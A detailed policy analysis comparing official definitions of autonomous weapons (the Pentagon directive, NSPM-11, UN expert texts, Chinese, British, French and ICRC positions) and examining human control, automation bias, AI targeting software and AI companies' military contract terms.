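Since the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect a radar's emissions and destroy the source. Just Security calls it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, and the definition of a "specific target group" supports this. An operator who sends a Harpy to search an area for enemy radars has named only a general class of target, so the drone selects which radar to attack. A US weapon that attacked in this way would need senior review. However, if the operator knew of one radar battery and confined the search to its position, the operator would in effect have selected the target, and the same drone could count as semi-autonomous.

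The directive takes this approach to missiles that lock on after launch. Suppose a helicopter crew fires at a tank behind a ridge. The missile's seeker, the sensor that guides it, switches on only near the end of the flight, and the missile homes in on what the seeker finds. The missile counts as semi-autonomous if the crew relies on tactics that maximise the probability that the seeker will find only the selected target. The directive sets no minimum for that probability. This matters little for a short flight, because a tank driving at 30 km/h covers only 250 metres in 30 seconds.

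Slower weapons give the target more time to move. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. At 30 km/h, each tank could by then be up to 10 km away, anywhere in an area of roughly 300 square kilometres. Just Security says it is unclear whether the swarm may search for the tanks one by one. If the drones had tracked each tank since the commander's order, they would still be attacking the targets the commander selected, but if they looked for anything resembling an enemy tank, they would be selecting targets by type, which a semi-autonomous weapon may not do. Under a general design rule in the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an attack as its commander intended must end the attack or get further input from an operator. If the enemy were jamming the radio link, the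 swarm could not get that input and would have to end the attack.

The Altius 600 and 700 drones, made by the US company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate their attacks. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", someone who supervises and can intervene. That would make the drones operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which would need senior review for any offensive use. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said the operator must make the final decision to attack. If so, the drones are semi-autonomous in practice and exempt from that review. The difference might be only a software setting, but a commander would need specific approval to change it for an offensive mission.

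In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without a radio link. If the reports are correct, the V2U is autonomous under the directive, and a US copy would not qualify for any of the exemptions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* nevertheless argues that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy, although Russia has come closest. CSIS's standard is stricter and requires a drone to take a goal and work out its own route, navigation, target and method of attack. The Pentagon's definition requires far less, and the Harpy met it three decades ago.

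### "Failure" and "unintended engagement"

One stated purpose of the directive is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". A failure includes any "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed", from causes such as software errors, jamming, decoys and human error. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The department aims to reduce such events to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

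These terms work well for malfunctions and deception. If a decoy tricks a drone into attacking a school bus, the drone has failed and the engagement was unintended. The terms are harder to apply to a strike that goes as planned but should never have happened. Suppose a commander selects a radar station near a border, the weapon destroys it, and a neighbouring country enters the war in response. The weapon performed as designed and hit its intended target, so neither term applies.

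Mistaken identity falls between these cases. An operator might select a vehicle that looks like a missile launcher but is a water truck. The operator intended to hit that vehicle, though not a water truck. The mention of human error suggests that the drafters wanted to include such mistakes, but the weapon did what it was supposed to do.

Escalation between machines is the most difficult case. Two rival navies might send uncrewed boats with automatic defences into the same strait. If one boat shot down an approaching drone, the other side's boat could respond to the shot, and within a minute both could be firing all their weapons. Each weapon would have worked as designed and attacked only the kinds of target its designers intended. If one of the boats were American, its weapons might have been exempt from senior review because they were defending an uncrewed vehicle.

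The harm here comes from the whole sequence of exchanges, whereas the directive's definition of an unintended engagement covers individual uses of force. The directive does require testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which could include such exchanges, but they can't test a weapon against enemy software they don't have. It also lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" as a cause of failure, but a weapon has failed only if it stops performing as intended.

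### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had the same basic structure. The differences that affect its scope and safeguards are these:

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must intervene | A "human operator" | An "operator", defined as a person |
| Target selection | The "determination" that a target "is to be engaged" | The "identification" of a target "for engagement" |
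| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group; a general class or model does not count |
| Unintended engagement | Force "resulting in damage to" unintended people or objects | Force "against" unintended people or objects |
| Standard for testing | "Ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
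| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No specific rule |
| Loss of control | An outcome to prevent, alongside unintended engagements | Only interference by "unauthorized parties" |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Those on the crewed platform or at the crewed site they defend | Also networked weapons and those defending uncrewed vehicles |
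| Waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No stated exception |

Horowitz called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and attributed their timing to the ten-year limit on directives. Kahn also thought the update mainly clarified the policy. Human Rights Watch found some improvements, such as the limit on geographic area, but criticised several of the new definitions.

The removal of "human" before "operator" matters less than it might seem, because both versions of the directive define an operator as a person, which rules out a computer program. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* argues instead, against Scharre, that the removal changes the definition of an autonomous weapon. The exclusion of computer programs does now depend on a single glossary entry, which a later edit could change without touching the main definition.

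Human Rights Watch had a stronger complaint about "unintended engagement". It was concerned that the new wording covers attacks on the wrong target but might omit unintended harm from attacks on the right one, such as when damage to infrastructure hurts civilians. A Pentagon official replied that the department had meant to broaden the term. Both have a point, because the term now covers a missile that is fired at an airliner and misses, causing no damage, but it covers indirect harm only if that harm qualifies as unacceptable collateral damage, a category that appears in both versions.

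The department also deleted several references to "control". The official said this was for technical accuracy, and that people had asked how control differed from judgment. Some passages of the 2012 text referred to loss of control "to unauthorized parties", meaning hijacking, which the new wording covers. Others referred only to "loss of control of the system", which could also describe a weapon that its own operators could no longer control. Under the 2023 text, such a case would have to count as an ordinary failure.

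In 2012, selecting a target meant deciding to attack it. The new definition says selection means identifying a target "for engagement", so someone could argue that software selects a tank as soon as it identifies it, even if a person then approves the shot. The department presumably did not intend this, because it still allows semi-autonomous weapons to identify potential targets and point them out to operators.

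Other changes are hard to describe as clarifications. Since 2023, the department has no longer needed senior approval to put a supervised autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle. It also dropped the rule for lost communications, which had given engineers a specific behaviour to design for and test. The general duty to end an attack or consult an operator partly overlaps with that rule, but it depends on what the commander intended. The change to the waiver is less serious than it looks, because a separate paragraph still requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

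### The 2026 order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, also directs national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid deployment of AI. The department had published no new version by early December, so the 2023 text remained the public one. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so Congress could learn of a revision before the public does.

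NSPM-11 requires military AI to be "controllable", a word the Pentagon had been removing, but does not define an autonomous weapon. Controllability means that people can "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct problems when necessary. This is weaker than the condition for operator-supervised weapons, whose operators must be able to stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A drone could satisfy the memorandum's definition if its operators saw that it had hit the wrong building and corrected the problem before the next flight.

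Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona questioned the short deadline in a 12 June letter. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also feared that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause such incidents, in the hope that a host country would then restrict US access to its bases or airspace.

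Others saw the revision as a chance to improve the directive. Just Security calls on the Pentagon to specify how narrowly a commander must define a specific target group, which would help in the case of the scattered tanks. CSIS calls for the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that directs weapons.

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Until the Pentagon issues a new text, officials will have to classify the command's armed drones under the 2023 definitions.

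## Autonomous weapons in other governments' papers and in the UN talks

The Pentagon wrote its definition to decide which of its own weapons need extra approval. Most other official definitions come from talks in Geneva on whether to restrict autonomous weapons, so they describe what states might have to give up. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. A government can also support a ban without giving up any weapons if it defines the banned class so narrowly that no existing weapon belongs to it.

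### China's five conditions

In a 2022 working paper for the talks, China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. It gave the unacceptable ones five basic characteristics, which it had used in 2018 to describe lethal autonomous weapons in general:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries a payload sufficient to kill.
2. Autonomy: no person intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
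3. Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns by itself from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics, as China's list suggests, no known weapon qualifies. A weapon with a working stop button does not meet the third condition, even if nobody would have time to press it. A weapon whose software recognises tanks and ignores everything else does not meet the fourth, and one whose software stays fixed after delivery does not meet the fifth. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a ban on this class would add little even if someone built such a weapon. China wrote that the characteristics "include" these five without being limited to them, but any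 further condition would only narrow the class.

Weapons that China classes as acceptable may be highly autonomous, but people must keep control of them and be able to suspend them at any time. Some weapons fit neither this class nor the unacceptable one. For example, a drone that attacks only radars but cannot be recalled is too selective to count as unacceptable, but it is not acceptable either because people cannot suspend its attack.

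### British, French and Red Cross definitions

British military doctrine used to set an even higher threshold for autonomy. In 2011, and again in 2017, it reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and able to choose their own course of action. It called machines that followed programmed rules to a predictable result "automated". The Ministry of Defence could therefore say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that this definition differed from those used by most other governments.

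The old British test also gives odd results now that language models can turn a commander's spoken order into a plan, which is arguably a form of understanding intent. A drone swarm run by such a model might pass the test, while a drone that hunts radars without human help would still fail it.

In 2022 the ministry changed its approach. It ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but did not say how much involvement that requires. It later told another Lords committee that an overly narrow definition could soon become outdated and hinder the international talks.

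France distinguishes fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it rejects, from partially autonomous ones, which it permits. In 2021 its defence ethics committee defined fully autonomous weapons as those that can change their own operating rules beyond a set framework and act without any assessment of the situation by military command. The partially autonomous class includes nearly every weapon an army might want. Commanders may delegate even the identification and engagement of targets to these weapons, but only within limits of time and space and with technical safeguards.

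The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a much broader definition. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". This covers even simple mines, as well as ship-defence guns like the Phalanx, in service since 1980. The ICRC does not ask for a ban on everything the definition covers, which would be over-inclusive. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is unlikely to change its function, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it.

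In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard examined twelve official definitions from states and international organisations, including NATO and the ICRC. They identified autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and the purpose of use as four essential features. The definitions emphasise different features and set different thresholds for them. For example, the US and ICRC definitions require only that the weapon acts without intervention, while China's also requires that it learns.

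Taddeo and Blanchard argue for a value-neutral definition, which describes the weapons without judging whether anyone should use them. Under their proposal, an autonomous weapon may be able to learn but doesn't have to be, and a person may supervise it. China's list is not value-neutral because it includes indiscriminate killing, which is a reason to condemn a weapon but has little to do with how autonomous it is.

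### One radar-hunting drone under each definition

A drone like Israel's Harpy arguably counts as autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. Its crew chooses a search area and a type of military radar signal, then launches it. The drone circles until it detects a matching signal, then dives onto the source with a warhead that can kill anyone nearby. This example assumes that the crew has no link to the drone after launch and that the drone's software does not learn.

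| Definition | Verdict | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Autonomous | The drone chooses which radar to attack |
| China, "unacceptable" | Outside | It attacks only radars and does not learn |
| China, "acceptable" | Outside | Nobody can suspend it after launch |
| UK, 2011 and 2017 | Outside | It follows rules and does not understand intent |
| UK, since 2022 | Unclear | Choosing the area and signal may or may not be enough human involvement |
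| France, fully autonomous | Outside | It cannot change its own operating rules |
| France, partially autonomous | Probably inside | Commanders set the limits, but it also needs safeguards |
| ICRC | Inside | It selects and strikes without intervention |
| Taddeo and Blanchard | Inside | It pursues and attacks a target by itself |
| UN experts, September 2026 | Inside | It chooses among the radars in a class |

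Meeting a definition of an autonomous weapon does not make the drone illegal. The ICRC's proposed rules would probably permit it because it attacks military radars, provided its users could predict and limit its effects. The rules would ban a similar drone that searched for people carrying rifles, even though the ICRC would classify both drones the same way.

### The definition that the UN experts agreed on

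In 2023 the CCW's members asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate, by consensus, "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft, the "rolling text", as the talks went on. The definition of these weapons changed noticeably between the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, and the report the group adopted on 4 September 2026. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the final definition in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

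| Part of the definition | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The thing itself | "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" | "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" |
| What it can do | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
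| Lethal effect | Not in the main sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Role of people | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |

The reference to loss of life could have been read to exclude a drone built to destroy equipment. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch ruled out that reading before the text was adopted without a vote. He explained that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the lethal effect, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A weapon designed only to destroy radar is therefore covered if its warhead can kill people.

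The word "select" is also disputed. Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that it could mean the whole process of choosing a target, starting with the operator's choice of a category. On that reading, people always do some of the selecting, and a government could argue that its radar-hunting weapon is not autonomous. In den Bosch recorded the opposite understanding, that the definition covers a weapon that finds individual targets within a class chosen by people. A "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation of vehicles, is different because the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked that group themselves.

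No delegation disputed this explanation when the chair invited comments, but his oral statement carries less weight than the text. The explanation also doesn't settle whether the definition covers a radar hunter that a crew sends against one known radar. People have picked the target, but the drone can still find others. The definition's main sentence is about that capability, while the passage on specific groups concerns how the crew uses the weapon.

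LUCAS is a US one-way attack drone that American forces used against Iran in February 2026. RSIS's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes it as navigating autonomously towards a target and exploding on impact. If its operators enter the target before launch, the UN definition does not cover it, even though it navigates autonomously.

Removing "functionally integrated" may matter more. In den Bosch said that the new phrase, "operating together", had the same meaning and avoided a term that delegations understood in different ways. EJIL: Talk! doubts this. The old phrase limited the system to components that the weapon needed to work, such as a missile's launcher. The new one could include a loose network in which one sensor spots a vehicle, a distant server identifies it and the nearest missile battery fires. The sensor might then count as part of a weapon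 and need the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons.

That reading would cover some software that a narrower text omits. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded that an earlier rolling text did not cover AI that only helps people decide what to target. The final definition might cover the same software if an army connected it to weapons that could fire without a person's approval.

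Before the final session, the ICRC urged states to keep all the draft elements as a baseline, including the definition, which it called "workable and principled". But it objected that the elements contained no ban on targeting people and no longer restricted attacks to military objectives by nature. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting, Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the result a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

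Türkiye accepted the report only with reservations. It interpreted "must" as referring to each state's existing obligations, and said that the terms "control" and "human judgment" set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

### The November 2026 review conference

The experts' report went to a review conference of all CCW members, scheduled for 16 to 20 November. Beforehand, 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil but not Britain, had asked for a mandate to negotiate, with 25 days of talks in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, lists Russia, the United States and Israel among those opposing a timetable for binding rules. By the middle of the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding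 text, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

The talks ran into the early hours of 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, an account sympathetic to a treaty, follows the changes in wording:

- The original proposal was to "negotiate" a legally binding "protocol" by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
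- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but have not settled its legal status. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from large arms producers such as the US and Russia. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that existing law was enough and that states should decide for themselves how to control these weapons. The US also largely preferred national controls.

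### Whether to agree on a definition first

Governments have good reason to want a definition before they negotiate, because they need to know which weapons they would have to give up. Without one, China could apply its five conditions to a ban on "lethal autonomous weapons" while Austria applied the ICRC's test, and both could claim to comply. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, named the definition as one of the main disagreements left after the September 2025 session.

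Supporters of faster negotiations reply that a provisional text is enough to begin. In September 2025, 42 states called the unfinished rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) puts the later total at more than 70. The ban on cluster munitions is a precedent. The states behind it committed in 2007 to banning those that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", and settled exactly which weapons that meant only at the final conference in 2008. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons does not define them, although there is much less doubt about what counts as one.

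How much the definition matters also depends on the rule. The experts' text prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. A state would gain little by arguing that its weapon was not autonomous, because the law of war applies to other weapons too. But the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would apply only to autonomous weapons, so a state could avoid the ban by persuading others that its weapon did not meet the definition.

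The events of 2026 support negotiating the definition and the rules together. The experts had agreed on a definition by September, yet Russia still refused to negotiate in November, so the lack of a definition was not the main obstacle. The definition was also easier to agree on because it was not binding. Türkiye stressed that it was "descriptive" and left future understandings open. A state that accepted broad wording on those terms would have strong reason to reopen it once the wording determined which of its weapons were illegal.

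## Human judgment, human control and software that chooses targets

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on whether a person intervenes before it attacks. They don't specify what that person must know or how much time they must have to think. Officials and campaigners use four different phrases for the human role, often as if the phrases meant the same thing.

A weapon has a "human in the loop" if it can attack only after a person authorises each attack. With a "human on the loop", it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Human Rights Watch popularised these terms in a 2012 report. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced "meaningful human control" in 2013 because it thought pressing a button was not enough. The phrase is usually taken to mean that a person must understand the weapon, the target and the surroundings well enough to foresee and limit what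 the attack will do, but there is no agreed test for "meaningful". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 instead uses the department's own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which it does not define.

| Phrase | A ship's gun shoots down missiles while a sailor watches | An officer approves a target chosen by software every 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Not met | Met |
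| Human on the loop | Met | Met, since nothing happens without approval |
| Meaningful human control | Probably met | Probably not met |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Met, in the Pentagon's view | Unclear |

The sailor probably has a better idea than the officer of what the weapon is about to hit, even though only the officer is in the loop.

In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not require this. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to activate the weapon, but a landmine also meets that standard.

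CSIS recorded two officers making the same mistake in 2021. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that policy required a person to authorise each engagement. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, thought that policy required a person in any decision to use lethal force against people. Pelini's error could have hindered his own office, because the directive expressly exempts some anti-drone defences from senior review. In 2026 the error had the opposite effect, giving the public assurance of a safeguard that does not exist.

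### Why the Pentagon leaves the phrase open

The United States argued in a 2018 paper for the UN talks in Geneva that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon, every kind of warfare or even every function within one weapon. It also distinguished judgment from manual control. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, and a missile that then steers itself may hit the right target more reliably than one a person guides by hand.

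The best argument for this view is that the time available to decide varies widely. The crew of a ship under attack by several missiles has seconds to respond, while staff planning a strike on a building may have days. Requiring a person to approve every shot would suit the planned strike, but the ship's crew might not be able to fire in time to save the ship. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that his team had drafted the text to adapt to new technologies. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, warned that any policy on this subject could be outdated within six months.

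The objection to requiring "appropriate" judgment is that the standard has no content, so nobody can show a breach of it. The officials who decide whether a weapon meets it work for the department that wants the weapon. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group, wants a minimum requirement that an operator approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment", and not merely rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations.

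Read literally, ARI's minimum would outlaw the ship's gun. But the Pentagon already treats such weapons separately by exempting supervised defences from senior review. It could do the same here by setting a minimum for planned attacks and making an exception for defence against incoming missiles. That would answer most of the American argument. The argument shows that one level can't suit every case, but not that planned attacks need no minimum.

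### Article 14 and "controllability"

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more specific about what an overseer must be able to do. It applies to high-risk civilian systems, so it would not cover an army's targeting software. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
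- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions in policing and border control where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate. Users of high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

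The White House's NSPM-11 requires the military counterpart, "controllability", which means only that people can monitor a system and correct problems. This rule applies to every AI technology that the national security agencies adopt, including software that the Pentagon's directive may not cover, but it requires much less than Article 14. If software mislabels a water truck as a missile launcher, an overseer under Article 14 should be able to interpret the label and reject it, whereas retraining the software after the strike would satisfy the memorandum.

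The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that, without the government's knowledge and approval, no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system that forces depend on. This protects troops from a supplier switching off its product during a war, but it also means that a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can't correct it without permission.

Neither text sets a minimum time for a decision. Article 14 comes closer to doing so, because a person who has no time to interpret an output cannot oversee the system effectively. However, a provider could argue that the user is responsible for the pace of work.

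### Software that proposes targets

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. The Pentagon's main example is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The system now combines drone, satellite and other intelligence feeds on a map. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, analysts check them, and the system sends the accepted ones through a digital queue to the officers who match them with weapons and authorise strikes. CSIS notes that Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record in March 2026, which gives it a regular place in the defence budget.

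Speed is the main attraction of such systems. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in 2024 that a US Army corps using Maven had about 20 people doing targeting work that took more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg the same year that one officer could sign off on up to 80 targets an hour with the system, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. She also reported that the corps's analysts identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Those accuracy figures are old for this technology, but the shorter review time does not depend on them.

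The shortest reported review times come from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing in the Israeli-Palestinian *+972 Magazine*, described a system called Lavender that rated people by their likelihood of belonging to an armed group. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers were his sources. They told him that:

- Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants
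- the army knew from a sample check that about 10% of its identifications were wrong
- officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.

Another tool, the Gospel, proposed buildings as targets. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The sources are anonymous and the military disputes them, so the 20-second figure is testimony, not a measurement. But both accounts could be accurate, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what people did.

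American forces have since used AI on a similar scale. NOTUS relays reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. That averages one every 86 seconds, but many officers work in parallel, so the average does not show how long each review took. Early in the war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. It is not known whether AI helped choose the school. Either way, an officer's approval is a weak safeguard if the officer sees the same wrong label as the software.

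Directive 3000.09 may treat the same targeting software differently depending on where it runs. A semi-autonomous weapon that points out targets to its operator must pass the directive's tests and allow appropriate human judgment. If the same function runs on a distant server that sends suggested targets to many weapons, it is unclear whether the directive applies. Even if officials counted Maven as a weapon system, it would probably be semi-autonomous and so exempt from senior review.

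This software may soon have a larger role. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had revised its doctrine on choosing targets, according to a summary on the Russian news site Life.ru, *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026). The summary describes a more important future role for AI in the process, a weaker claim than its headline ("The Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets for strikes in future wars"). Doctrine guides how military staffs plan attacks, and changing it does not trigger a review of any weapon.

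### Does a person's approval catch mistakes?

Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s, at first mainly in aviation. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) put students in a simple flight simulator and gave half of them a computer aid that was usually right. All the students could also check gauges that were never wrong. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid missed it about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about 65% of cases.

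In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with almost no experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew more.

Neither experiment involved trained targeting officers, who might be more careful than students or more hurried. The two studies still suggest different remedies. Horowitz and Kahn's result supports training, because overreliance was not greatest among the people who knew AI best. But Skitka and colleagues' students had reliable instruments and often did not use them, while an officer with 20 seconds per target may have no such instrument to check, a problem that training can't help much with.

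### Would the CSIS definition cover an "approve" button?

CSIS proposed in 2026 that the Pentagon treat the software that directs a drone or missile as part of the weapon. The directive's test of selecting and engaging targets without further intervention would stay, but it would apply to that software as well as to the munitions. CSIS wants the military to experiment with such software sooner, under the same testing and accountability as other weapons.

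The CSIS definition works well for software that commands a drone swarm by itself. Suppose a program detects vehicles, assigns a drone to each and orders the attacks. Under this definition, the program is an autonomous weapon. Officials who looked only at the drones might not find one, because each drone just flies to the coordinates it receives and doesn't select a target.

If the program shows each target to an officer and attacks only when the officer clicks "approve", the click is a further intervention, so the program falls outside the definition, however fast the officer clicks. It might still be covered, because the definition depends on what an agent is "capable of" doing. If an administrator could turn off the approval step in the settings, the program could select and engage targets by itself. But that is true of many programs connected to weapons, and CSIS doesn't explain whether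 intending to keep the step on would exempt them, as it can under the current directive.

A system like Maven, which only recommends targets to people who then order the strikes, is further from meeting the definition because it cannot engage targets itself. But CSIS also writes that the directive would cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That looser description includes Maven, whether or not a person must approve each strike, and could also include an agent that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers.

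S. 4697, a bill before the U.S. Congress, defines an autonomous weapon as a weapon system that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further intervention. This is broader than the directive's definition, which uses "select and engage". Because the bill uses "or", software that only identified targets would qualify if it counted as a weapon system. An ordinary homing missile would also qualify, because it engages its target without further intervention after launch.

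A narrower change to the definition would count an approval as intervention only if the operator has the time and information to reject the target. If an officer had 20 seconds and no access to the underlying intelligence, pressing the approval button would not count as intervention, and the software would be classed as autonomous. This would be harder to check than whether a button exists, but officials could start with the system's logs of how long operators take and how often they reject a target.

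### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed two contractual limits, which barred the military from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed the two limits.

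Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February that fully autonomous weapons, which he described as taking people out of the loop entirely, might one day be necessary, but that current models were not reliable enough for them. He did not object to partly autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's limits allowed software that proposes targets to an officer. The reported use of Claude against Iran would not have breached those limits as long as people approved the strikes.

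"Any lawful use" would have permitted much more. No US statute bans autonomous weapons, and the directive allows them, in some cases without senior review. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, so a company that accepted the phrase would be agreeing to uses the Pentagon might approve later. On surveillance, agencies can lawfully buy some personal data from commercial brokers, and a capable model could combine those records into detailed profiles of very large numbers of people.

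OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. The terms it published let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract referred to the 2023 directive as it stood, so a later revision would not loosen the terms. However, the condition is weak because the directive requires human judgment, which the United States has long distinguished from control. It might have no effect on a weapon that had passed senior review. OpenAI also said that it would supply its models only through the cloud, not install them on devices such as drones, and that its own cleared staff would stay involved. A model in a data centre could still command drones over a network, which is the arrangement that concerns CSIS.

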